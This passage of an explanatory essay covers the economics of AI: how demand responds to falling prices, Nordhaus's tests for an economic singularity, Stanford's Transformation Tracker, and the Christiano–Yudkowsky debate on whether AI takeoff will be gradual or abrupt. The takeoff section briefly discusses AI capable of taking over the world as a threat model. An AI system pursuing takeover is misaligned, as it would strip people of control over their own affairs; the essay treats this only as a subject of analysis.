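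The Gemini case suggests that a low price can attract new kinds of use. However, a new model brings a new price and new abilities at once, and a large app might have joined OpenRouter that month for another reason. Fradkin left open how use responds to price, because measuring this requires price changes within a single model. He and his co-authors later examined more releases and found that most made little difference to the growth of total use.

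The bias can also go in the opposite direction, making customers look less sensitive to price than they are. When demand jumps and computing is scarce, sellers can keep prices high and still sell everything they have, so high prices coincide with heavy use.

One might object that a better product is effectively a cheaper one. If a model costs the same as last year's and is twice as useful, the price per unit of usefulness has halved. Zhu's estimates fit this view, since the average list price in his data rose slightly and the whole fall in quality-adjusted prices came from better models. Measured this way, much of the extra spending that an economist would otherwise attribute to better quality is a response to lower prices.

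But the objection holds only if customers can make up for a weaker model by using it more. A hundred answers from a weak model may not help with a problem that only a strong model can solve. In such cases the new model creates a market that no discount on the old one could have created. Forecasts of spending also depend on why it has risen. If better models were the main cause, spending could fall once models stop improving, even if they keep getting cheaper. Cheaper chips alone could sustain it if lower prices were the main cause.

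### Lighting and computers

We can't yet measure how demand for AI responds to price in the long run because AI has had paying customers for too short a time. Other technologies with falling prices have much longer records, and lighting has one of the longest.

*The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) covers three centuries of British lighting. It measures the price of light itself, whether from candles, gas or electricity, so its unit is closer to a completed task than to a token. Between 1800 and 2000 the real price of light fell about 3,000-fold, and total use rose about 40,000-fold.

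Those two figures imply that spending on light rose about 13-fold and that the elasticity was about 1.3. This estimate has the same identification problem, because Britain had several times as many people in 2000 as in 1800, and their incomes were much higher. They would have bought more light even if its price had never changed.

Fouquet and Pearson estimated the price elasticity of demand for light in different periods, controlling for income. It rose to about 1.7 between the 1840s and the 1890s, when gas, paraffin and then electric lamps were replacing candles, then fell quickly during the twentieth century to below one. A likely reason is that people who had lit one room for an hour in the evening found many uses for cheaper light. Once they could light every room for as long as they liked, further price cuts gave them little reason to buy more.

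Demand for lighting was not very elastic at first, so a low estimate for AI today would not rule out a higher one later. An elasticity above one during AI's expansion would probably not last if people eventually ran out of uses for AI. But AI can do many more kinds of work than a lamp can, so that could take a long time.

Computers followed a similar path over a shorter time. In *Technological Change and the Demand for Computers* (1967), Gregory Chow estimated an elasticity of about 1.4 from American data for 1955 to 1965, after adjusting prices for quality. American businesses' spending on computers and related equipment kept rising until 2000, when it reached roughly $100 billion, or about 1 per cent of GDP. In 2010 spending was about the same in dollars, although the quality-adjusted price had fallen by more than half.

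Buyers before 2000 were getting much better machines as well as lower prices, so the growth was not simply a response to price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026 journal version) compares AI with earlier technologies. It describes the history of personal computers and smartphones as "modest price declines paired with order-of-magnitude capability gains", in a passage quoted in asator's German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Similarly, OpenRouter customers in 2025 paid about the same per token for better models.

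Spending on computers levelled off partly because businesses rented servers from cloud companies and consumers bought smartphones instead. The elasticity for one product can therefore fall below one while total spending on computing keeps growing. Similarly, chatbots could become so cheap that people spend less on them in total, while companies spend more on agents. A developer that sold only chatbots would then lose revenue, and the investment loop would depend more on agents than on further price cuts for chatbots.

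## Whether information takes a growing share of the economy

Spending on a technology can keep rising while its share of the economy falls, because the rest of the economy is growing too. For some years, whether that share rises or falls hardly matters to a company that sells AI. But AI spending can keep growing faster than the economy only by taking a larger and larger share of it, so the investment loop eventually depends on that share.

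William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics at Yale, used shares of this kind to test whether explosive growth is approaching. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) defines a singularity as progress in computing and AI crossing some boundary, after which economic growth rises rapidly. He circulated a first version in 2015, and the figures below come from his open draft of January 2017.

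Nordhaus distinguishes progress in computing from economic growth. He estimates that the real cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, while output showed no comparable change. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who popularised the idea of a singularity, had expected growth to speed up along with computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares his forecasts with the record and finds only two years when American growth exceeded 3.5 per cent, 2004 and 2021. It attributes both to ordinary economic swings, the first to a housing boom and the second to the recovery from the pandemic. Nordhaus argues that an economy needs more than information. "Consumers may love their iPhones, but they cannot eat the electronic output," he writes, and producers need labour, energy and materials as well as data.

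### When a cheaper good gains share

Whether rapid progress in one part of the economy spreads to the whole depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. When one good becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, buyers shift towards it, and the ratio of the two quantities changes by σ per cent. This is similar to the price elasticity of AI services, but it compares two goods instead of measuring demand for one.

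If σ is the same at every price, then

spending on information ÷ spending on everything else = B × (relative price of information)^(1−σ)

where B stands for tastes and everything else that affects the choice. Suppose a household spends $20 of every $100 on information, and the relative price of information halves.

| σ | Information bought, relative to everything else | Information's share of spending |
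|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.7 times as much | falls from 20% to 17.4% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | stays at 20% |
| 1.25 | 2.4 times as much | rises from 20% to 22.9% |

The household buys more information in every row, but information's share of spending rises only when σ is above one, because the quantity then grows by a larger factor than the price falls.

The same rule applies to consumption, where a person might choose between a streaming subscription and a restaurant meal, and to production, where a firm might choose between software and staff. For the firm, σ measures how easily it can replace one with the other.

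### Baumol's disease and its reverse

The economist William Baumol described the low-σ case in the 1960s, starting from the performing arts. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay in industries where each worker produces far more than before, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying concerts, nursing and haircuts, these slow-improving services absorb a growing share of spending and pull the whole economy's growth rate down towards their own. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

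Nordhaus calls the reverse "cost euphoria". If σ is above one, spending moves towards whatever is improving fastest, and average growth rises.

Cost euphoria has a ceiling, however. In a simple economy with two kinds of consumer good,

growth of consumption = (information's share × its productivity growth) + (the other share × its productivity growth)

Overall productivity growth is an average of growth across sectors, so it can't exceed growth in the fastest sector. If productivity grows 10 per cent a year in information and not at all elsewhere, overall growth can approach 10 per cent but never pass it.

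Information's share of spending would also grow very slowly. With a σ of 1.25, the ratio of information spending to other spending rises by about 2.5 per cent a year. Nordhaus applies this to computers and related equipment, which made up about 2 per cent of spending in 2000 and were getting about 10 per cent cheaper each year relative to other goods. After a decade their share would have been 2.6 per cent, close to what happened, and growth in total consumption would have risen from 1.20 to 1.26 per cent a year. At that pace, information would need about 150 years to reach half of all spending.

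### Why production has no such ceiling

Firms use information capital (computers, communications equipment and software) to make more of it. An engineer, for example, uses a computer to design the next computer, while a household's streaming subscription doesn't help anyone produce another subscription. This difference is why Nordhaus finds that growth can accelerate without limit only on the production side.

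In his model, labour and information capital produce a single kind of output, which people can either consume or invest in more capital. Labour grows slowly or not at all, and all technological progress takes the form of better capital. The outcome again depends on σ.

- If σ is below one, labour becomes the bottleneck. Capital's share of income shrinks towards zero, and output per person eventually stops growing, however fast computers improve.
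- If σ is exactly one, the shares stay constant and growth settles at a steady rate.
- If σ is above one, capital's share climbs towards 100 per cent. Labour then hardly limits production, and output depends on capital alone.

In the last case, growth late in the process is

growth of output = h + s × (output ÷ capital)

where h is the rate at which capital improves and s is the share of output that people invest. The first term comes from better capital and the second from more of it. Since each unit of capital keeps getting more productive, output divided by capital also grows at the rate h, and the second term grows exponentially.

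Suppose capital improves by 10 per cent a year, people invest a fifth of output, and each dollar of capital yields 50 cents of output a year. Growth is then 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 20 per cent. Seven years later, a dollar of capital yields about a dollar a year, and growth is 30 per cent. After another seven years growth is about 50 per cent, and after seven more it is about 90 per cent. Growth accelerates even though h, the rate at which capital improves, stays at 10 per cent throughout.

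### The simulation

This result surprised Nordhaus, so he checked it numerically. He held labour constant, let capital improve by 10 per cent a year and set σ at 1.25. In the simulation, growth rises gently for decades, then accelerates sharply after about 70 years. Wages are growing 200 per cent a year by year 80, although workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. Growth passes 20 per cent a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passes 80 per cent.

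The long wait follows from how slowly shares respond. In this kind of model,

capital's share ÷ labour's share = a constant × (effective capital per worker)^((σ−1)/σ)

where effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity. With a σ of 1.25 the exponent is only 0.2. If capital starts with a third of income, reaching 80 per cent means raising the ratio on the left from 0.5 to 4, which is three doublings. Effective capital per worker has to double 15 times to achieve that.

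| σ | Doublings of effective capital per worker | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 33 | 8.6 billion-fold |
| 1.25 | 15 | 33,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 9 | 512-fold |
| 2 | 6 | 64-fold |

Technology improving at 10 per cent a year would take more than a century to produce 15 doublings on its own. The simulation takes less time because people also accumulate more capital, and do so faster as output grows.

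The answer is extremely sensitive to σ when σ is close to one. Economists could easily disagree about its value by enough to move the predicted explosion from this century to a date too remote to matter in practice. The answer also depends heavily on the assumed 10 per cent rate of improvement. Nordhaus notes that slower improvement would greatly lengthen the wait, and by the same logic faster improvement would shorten it.

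### What consumers did when prices fell

Nordhaus tested the consumption side with American data on 89 categories of spending, from housing to telephone services, between 1929 and 2012. He asked whether the categories whose prices fell fastest gained or lost share of spending. The test assumes that technology, not demand, caused the differences in price.

Categories with falling relative prices tended to lose share slightly. For 1948 to 1969, a category whose relative price fell by 1 per cent typically lost about 0.9 per cent of its share, which means people bought hardly any more of it. The estimate for 1929 to 1948 is in the same direction but is smaller and too imprecise to mean much. Over the whole period, the pattern fits Baumol's disease rather than its reverse, but the effect has been small, reducing consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

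Information was an exception. Nordhaus grouped six categories, including telecommunications, internet services and information equipment. Their prices fell steadily, and their combined share rose in every period he examined. That would be consistent with a σ above one, but he found no consistent sign of this when he compared the six with one another. The share could also have risen because the products changed. Internet access didn't exist for most of the period, so its share could only go up, and phones in 2012 did things that no phone had done at any price in 1990. Estimates of demand for AI also have to separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of better products.

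A technology's share of the economy can fall even when the technology succeeds. Food takes up far less of a typical budget than it did a century ago, largely because farms became so productive, and people eat better. If AI made legal advice almost free and people soon had all the advice they wanted, law's share of spending would collapse even as more people benefited from it.

Spending shares also leave out what people get for free, and Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate of generative AI's value to its users suggests that the omission is large. This is a serious problem when shares are used to judge living standards, but a much smaller one when they are used as a guide to funding.

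### Six tests of production

Explosive growth could come only from the production side, and Nordhaus proposed six signs that would distinguish an approaching explosion from steady growth. The verdicts on these signs come from the 2017 draft.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What American data showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Estimates on both sides of one | Ambiguous |
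| Productivity growth speeding up | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, about a century away |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Up, mainly in software and research | Positive, more than a century away |
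| Unmeasured progress in computing showing up in other industries | No general acceleration | Negative |

The model's prediction depends on the first sign, which is also the hardest to measure. Estimates in the studies Nordhaus reviewed range from 0.7 for American manufacturing to about 1.25 for a group of countries. His own estimate for American business between 1948 and 2014 is 1.08 if he doesn't allow for a steady bias in technology towards labour or capital, and 0.66 if he does. The first figure implies an eventual explosion in growth, though a very distant one, and the second implies stagnation.

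Capital includes lorries and office blocks, so Nordhaus also estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between information capital and other capital. For information-processing equipment, it was 1.57 from 1929 to 2015, but only 0.71 from 2000 to 2015. In the later period it was 1.25 for software and 0.60 for computers. As computer prices fell, firms no longer bought enough extra machines to keep computers' share of the capital stock from falling. American businesses' spending on computers similarly stopped growing after 2000. These estimates are crude. The method divides the change in an asset's share by the change in its relative price, and it gives a σ of 387 for research and development in the 1990s.

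The two positive results are weak evidence about computers. Nordhaus's measure of capital's share counts all income other than pay, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed. He warns that housing and measurement problems may explain much of the increase. In the fifth test, the strongest growth was in intellectual property, which includes drug research and film catalogues as well as software, while the share of computers and similar equipment was falling.

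### Progress the statistics might miss

The sixth test addresses an objection from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics missed an explosion in productivity. Nordhaus accepts that statisticians miss some progress. For example, a phone's camera cost its manufacturer about $20 and took pictures as good as those from a separate camera costing $100 to $200, but American statisticians made no explicit adjustment for such improvements in phones.

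Nordhaus then points out that businesses make about 77 per cent of information technology purchases, so the error would show up in their productivity figures. If statisticians overlooked improvements in an airline's computers, for example, the airline would fill more seats with what looked like the same equipment, and its measured productivity would jump. Between 1987 and 2014, computer and electronics makers recorded productivity growth of about 8 per cent a year, but he found no general acceleration in other industries.

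This clever test is fairly convincing for business use. The result for consumers' purchases is less settled, partly because the draft contains an arithmetic error. These purchases amount to about 2.5 per cent of GDP. Nordhaus calculates that if statisticians underestimated productivity growth for these purchases by 10 percentage points a year, measured national productivity growth would be 0.025 points too low. The correct figure is 0.25 points (10 per cent of 2.5 per cent), ten times his. That is substantial when measured productivity is growing at about 1 per cent a year, but it would not amount to explosive growth missing from the statistics, and Nordhaus chose the 10 points as an extreme case.

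### The century-long forecast

To estimate how far away a singularity is, Nordhaus extended the two positive trends in a straight line until they reached 80 per cent. Capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information's share of capital would take more than a century. In the 2017 draft, he concluded that the singularity "is not near". The introduction to the published version calls that conclusion tentative and adds that the tests can give early warning.

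The economist Robin Hanson discussed the 2015 version in a blog post, *Failed Singularity Model*. A summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists falling prices for capital goods and accelerating wages among that version's tests, in place of the elasticity and hidden-progress tests. Hanson noted that the evidence contradicted four of the six predictions, and that the best estimates also put the elasticity between labour and capital below one. He concluded that the data had rejected this model, which he called "far from the only possible economic model of a singularity". He still thought it set a good standard, and he challenged readers to find a simple model that fitted the data better.

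Hanson's reading is fair, but it weakens the forecast of a century. If the data contradict the model, there is no particular reason to rely on the model's 80 per cent threshold or on the date when a trend will cross it. If the model is right, extending the trend in a straight line gives too late a date. In the simulation, capital's share rises faster as it climbs, because a larger share speeds up growth and faster growth increases investment.

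A more basic difficulty is that σ might change. In Nordhaus's example, an airline that goes from two pilots to one doubles its output per pilot, but when it goes from one to none, its output no longer depends on pilots. Every estimate of σ comes from decades in which computers made each pilot, clerk or engineer more productive but left at least one in place. An AI that could do the whole job would be a much better substitute than anything in the data, and no trend fitted to that period could have predicted it.

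Nordhaus's partial reply is that innovation creates new tasks while machines take over old ones, and people may keep an advantage in the new ones. He concedes that sufficiently capable machines would automate tasks faster than new ones appear.

One participant in the forum discussion objected that the tests use a small amount of recent data and a model that makes strong assumptions about technological change. They still considered stagnating productivity real evidence, and on that kind of evidence alone would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50 per cent, while keeping a meaningful chance of one soon. The conclusion depends heavily on the period examined. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) accepts that income per person in the richest economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. But he also looks at the past 10,000 years, over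 which world growth accelerated greatly, and takes seriously the possibility of growth above 30 per cent a year by 2100.

The tests also predate ChatGPT and the building of data centres on today's scale. The files in *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which accompany the published article, include data that Nordhaus last changed in 2014 and 2019.

### The Transformation Tracker

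Brynjolfsson's research group at Stanford now maintains the ongoing scorecard that Nordhaus had hoped for. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents it as the Transformation Tracker, a set of 12 indicators updated monthly.

The Lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information's share of capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It dropped unmeasured productivity for a similar reason, though it plans to add an indicator from its GDP-B project, which is meant to count the benefits of free goods.

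It left out the ratio of capital to output because theory doesn't settle which way the ratio should move. The ratio may rise at first, as companies add machines before automation raises output much, then fall as each machine produces more. In Nordhaus's equation, output per unit of capital rises without limit. His test instead checks whether it falls, because the test adjusts capital for quality, so that a computer twice as fast counts as roughly two computers.

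The Lab added other measures to these, such as energy use and real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand higher rates. More productive capital should also raise rates. Nordhaus instead writes in his draft that interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates. The Lab's reasoning fits his model better, since capital that yields ever more output should earn a high return.

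For each indicator, the Lab fits a straight-line trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019 and measures how the indicator's ups and downs persist from one period to the next. It then simulates many paths for the years after 2019, all centred on the trend's value in 2010, and compares the latest year's average with them. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

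The edition of 1 July 2026 reads as follows.

| Indicator | Evidence for transformation |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild |
| Real interest rates | Mild |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |
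| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest of any industry | Neutral |

The indicators gave two strong readings, four mild and none contradictory. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, chance alone would produce about two mild readings, two contradictory ones and perhaps one strong. But several of the indicators measure closely related things, and the results also depend a good deal on the choice of 2010 as the centre. Any indicator that was already rising before 2019 and has simply continued will sit well above its 2010 level. The Lab chose 2010 deliberately, because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. Both strong readings come from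 indicators that the Lab describes as continuing their historical upward trends. They confirm that Nordhaus's two positive trends have lasted, but they don't show that AI has made those trends steeper.

The rise in information-processing equipment's share is mild, but it reverses a decline and returns the share to a level last seen in the early 2000s. Data-centre construction is an obvious possible cause. However, companies have been building ahead of demand, so the share may partly reflect what investors expect AI to earn. Scarce, expensive chips could also raise the share, the opposite of the mechanism by which it rises in Nordhaus's model.

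The supply-chain measures track that mechanism most closely. They estimate how much of a dollar spent on a product eventually goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, counting every supplier along the way. If capital's share for electronics were 100 per cent, machines would be making machines with no human help, the loop that produces unbounded growth. That share has been flat or falling slightly. This is better evidence against an explosion under way than the national capital share is evidence for one, because the national figure includes rents and profits unrelated to automation.

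Nothing in the July edition looks like the start of an impact takeoff. American output grew at about its historical average rate, far below the roughly 19 per cent a year that would double it in four years.

### How much warning a share can give

Aggregate shares are lagging indicators, and the Lab says it chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading ones. Shares lag partly because firms take time to reorganise, and partly because a small sector can grow fast for years before its share is noticeable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales, at about $108 billion a year, are roughly 0.1 per cent of world output. If those sales tripled every year while the rest of the economy stood still, they would reach 0.9 per cent of output after two years, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, and 8 per cent after four.

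Markets can keep funding AI's growth for now, even though information's share of the economy changes slowly, because AI is so small that its developers can multiply their revenue several times by taking money from other software, advertising or office budgets. But if AI revenue kept growing at anything like its present rate, it would outgrow those budgets within about five years. Then either information would have to take a much larger share of the economy than it ever has, presumably including much of what employers now spend on wages, or AI revenue growth would have to slow sharply. Capital's share has been rising by about half a percentage point a year, which is far too slow to accommodate continued growth at that rate.

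Which of these happens depends on how well AI substitutes for people. If σ stays near or below one, the tasks AI can't do, such as building, nursing or winning a licence from a regulator, will limit how much cheap cognitive work adds to output. Takeoff could then be fast by Davidson's measure of capability and slow by Christiano's measure of output. If better AI pushes σ well above one, shares could change far faster than they ever have. Effective compute for the largest training runs has recently doubled roughly four times a year, and at that rate 15 doublings take about four years instead of a century. But the 15 doublings apply to all of the economy's capital, which would grow more slowly because most of it is buildings and machines that better algorithms do not multiply.

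## Whether market investment makes takeoff gradual or abrupt

Forecasters have disagreed since at least 2008 about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually or suddenly, and much of the disagreement is now about how investors will behave. Information's share of the economy changes slowly, but a company can multiply its AI budget within a year.

The 2008 debate was between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many technologies improving over decades, each invention making others possible, and no single moment standing out. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human to far beyond human in a few hours to a few years. Hanson also thought the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains running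 on computers. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, so his scenario now looks less relevant, and Christiano has become the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff.

### The case for a gradual takeoff

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, set out most of the argument, and he added to it in a long written exchange with Yudkowsky in September 2021. It has four premises:

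1. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will already be worth a great deal.
3. Investors will therefore pay for it, and for the weaker versions before it.
4. A field with that much money and that many people in it has few large improvements left for anyone to find suddenly.

A worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so it usually comes first. Christiano thinks this has held for most technologies, and that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception. He also argues that an AI slightly less intelligent than an incredibly intelligent one would make the economy grow almost as fast and give its owner almost as much military power.

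Christiano argues that investors seeking profit would have good reason to fund AI that could transform the world before anyone trains AI that could take it over. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of takeover, then six months earlier, he argues, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train a less capable AI that could still transform the world, because that AI would have earned enormous profits in the meantime.

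The premise about crowded fields came up when Yudkowsky mentioned AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat professional Go players about a decade earlier than the trend in computer Go had suggested. Christiano answered that computer Go had been a small field, where an individual programmer could hold the record until a large laboratory started spending money on it, and that big improvements are easier to make where nobody has spent much. He expected AI to be a very different field from computer Go by the time it became powerful. He estimated that research spending in 2021 was roughly $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and guessed that it would reach trillions. A newcomer would then be competing with an industry that had already paid to find the easy improvements.

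### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepts that some worse version always comes first, but denies that it has to come much earlier or be worth much. He compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. The two reactors are almost identical, but only the second is useful or dangerous. He expects something similar once AI can improve itself.

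He also points out that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only humans went on to build spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines, so a small change could produce a large, accidental gain in those abilities. Companies will be trying to make AI useful from the start, and should find such gains as early as they can. This is a good reason to put little weight on the chimpanzee example, but it doesn't rule out a threshold in AI design that companies can't cross until they have the right idea, however hard they try.

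Even a very capable AI might earn little. Yudkowsky notes that cutting the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour adds little value when testing and approval take far longer. An AI able to drive a car might wait years for permission to do so. Competition could also hold down a developer's earnings. A technology with nearly all the right ideas can still fail in the market. Yudkowsky says nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

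Christiano doubted that regulation could close off so much of the economy. Factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computer chips all have room for improvement, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. He also thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars in annual revenue just by taking over existing technology budgets.

Yudkowsky challenges the market argument most directly on how companies decide to invest. He says a slightly worse AI may exist but not be the one whose exciting result leads a board to "go all in" and spend $100 million on a larger version. Investment would then follow a striking demonstration rather than grow in step with the technology. This could happen even with sensible investors, since a board that can't tell a promising method from a dead end may be right to wait, and its spending will still jump when the answer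 becomes clear.

These replies show that premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, but not that AI is one of the exceptions. Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky's view ruled out almost nothing that might happen before the final jump.

### Which field is crowded?

Whether a field looks crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. A critic of Christiano made this point after the 2021 exchange, using the Wright brothers as an example. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many had worked on flight in general, including balloons and airships. If a small team builds a powerful AI by a new method, a defender of Christiano could say that the new method was an uncrowded field. If defenders can always redraw the boundary afterwards, no outcome can count against the argument.

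Christiano answered that the same objection would apply to solar panels, rockets or semiconductors, and that sudden leaps account for only a minority of progress in such technologies. A new method usually starts out worse than the one it eventually replaces. Nobody in a small field may notice it until it takes the lead, but people in a large field start investing well before then, so an observer can track the progress of both methods and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. His examples were digital computers and deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind modern AI.

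This answer helps only if forecasters decide in advance which methods belong to the same field. They could, for example, group methods that compete for the same investors, chips and researchers. By that standard, a new approach to general-purpose AI would belong to a very crowded field today, and its inventors could probably raise money as soon as it showed promise. It might still surprise everyone outside the laboratory if its inventors kept it secret.

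The critic also suggested that crowding may be an effect of steady progress. A field with many small, profitable improvements to work on and fund attracts more ordinary researchers and investors than one that depends on a single brilliant idea. If so, the large number of people now working on AI is evidence that recent progress has come in small steps, but more money won't remove a large step that lies ahead.

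### What extra effort does

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a simple equation for how fast an AI system improves:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

He calculates the rate of improvement by dividing effort, which he calls "optimization power", by resistance, which he calls "recalcitrance". Effort is skilled work on the system and the resources that make that work effective. Resistance is how much effort a given improvement takes. If effort is 100 and resistance is 50, the system improves by 2 units a year. If effort rises tenfold and resistance stays the same, it improves by 20 units a year.

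Bostrom expects effort to increase as a system starts to look promising, because success attracts money and talent. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, describes a similar effect in Davidson's takeoff model. Exciting demonstrations draw in investors, which the model represents as a wake-up time when spending suddenly starts growing faster. On this account, markets speed up takeoff because progress in AI attracts more investment just when AI is becoming powerful.

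But investment also makes further progress harder, because researchers use up the easier improvements. In the chip industry, effort rose about 18-fold over four decades, while the effort needed for each improvement rose by about as much, so the rate of improvement stayed the same.

The timing of investment therefore matters as well as the amount. If effort rises over many years, resistance has time to rise with it as the easy improvements are used up, but a sudden jump in effort comes while many easy improvements remain because nobody has paid to look for them.

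### Investment overhang

An investment overhang is profitable AI investment that nobody has yet made. Spending can jump once investors notice it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates the idea with a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When its chief executive hires one, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. The company would seem to have made a huge leap, though it had only fixed an obvious oversight.

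The idea reconciles much of the disagreement. Heavy early investment leaves less room for a jump, as Christiano expects, while late investment can produce the jump that Yudkowsky fears. Christiano largely accepts this. He told Yudkowsky that their views would move closer together if total research spending went from $100 billion over AI's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a very fast takeoff was likely if people refused for some time to use AI to speed up AI research, then changed their minds.

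Two imaginary markets differ only in when spending rises. In both, better chips and algorithms together multiply effective compute by 4 each year even if spending stays flat, and the largest training run costs $10 million at the start and $10 billion six years later. In the early market, spending on the largest run rises about 3.2-fold every year. In the late market, it stays at $10 million for five years and rises to $10 billion in the sixth.

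| | Early market | Late market |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in year 5 | $3.2 billion | $10 million |
| Cost of the largest run in year 6 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth in effective compute, first five years | 324,000-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Growth in effective compute, sixth year | 13-fold | 4,000-fold |
| Total growth over six years | 4.1 million-fold | 4.1 million-fold |

Both markets end with the same effective compute, but developers in the early market have far more capable systems along the way, so customers and governments get years of experience with them. In the late market, most of the progress comes in a single year. Early investment brings advanced AI sooner and makes its final arrival less abrupt.

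The example exaggerates how fast spending could rise in a late market. A company can approve a thousandfold larger budget in an afternoon, but it can't buy a thousand times as many chips if nobody has built the factories. If spending could grow at most tenfold a year, the increase would take three years, and effective compute would grow 40-fold each year. That is still three times the early market's annual growth. Algorithms would probably also have improved more slowly during the years of low spending, leaving more for researchers to discover once spending rose.

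An overhang can grow while investors wait. If the computation a dollar buys rises 1.4-fold a year, a dollar would buy more than 800 times as much after 20 years of neglect, and the eventual jump would be correspondingly larger. This supports the argument in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if powerful AI arrives soon than if it arrives late. If investors keep spending throughout the longer wait, however, no overhang builds up and the argument loses this support.

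Investors can also build too much. Canal and railway building in the nineteenth century ended with substantial overcapacity, which a Federal Reserve research note (2026) calls "capital overhang". Companies that have overbuilt can't cause a jump by catching up on neglected investment, but too many data centres could cause a different kind of jump in AI. If somebody discovered a much better algorithm while chips stood idle, developers could use it at large scale without waiting for new construction.

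### What has happened since ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 looked like the kind of trigger Yudkowsky had described. Language models had been improving for years, but a free product that anyone could try changed how companies saw them. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI less than two months after the release. Capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle is forecast to rise from $155 billion in 2022 to $755 billion in 2026, an average increase of nearly 50 per cent a year.

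That is a very large response, but it has taken years. Frontier training also shows little sign of a sudden break. Epoch AI describes the years since 2020, before and after ChatGPT, with a single trend of about fivefold annual growth in training compute. It estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the rate in the imaginary early market. Investors had neglected profitable opportunities, as Yudkowsky expected, but they corrected this gradually enough for progress to remain fairly continuous.

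The two men also discussed Codex, a programming model OpenAI had released shortly before. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually, which would put it under $320 million after five doublings. Programming tools have earned much more than that. Anthropic alone collected $13.1 billion in usage fees in the first half of 2026, and even if only a tenth of that came from programming, it would amount to about $2.6 billion a year. Christiano was right that AI would become valuable well before it could do everything, but he greatly underestimated how quickly that would happen.

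Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if almost every programmer were using it within two years. That forecast was hard to get wrong, but he added that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex. Programming has since become one of AI's largest markets.

Nvidia's case is less favourable to Christiano's faith in competition. In 2021 he believed the company was selling its chips at about ten times their cost, and he expected rivals to erode that advantage. Yudkowsky replied that such a large mark-up was hard to reconcile with a world where companies quickly seize every opportunity. Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue then rose about 18-fold in four years. This suggests that competitors can take a long time to capture even huge, visible profits, though it doesn't show that the mark-up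 stayed at ten times cost.

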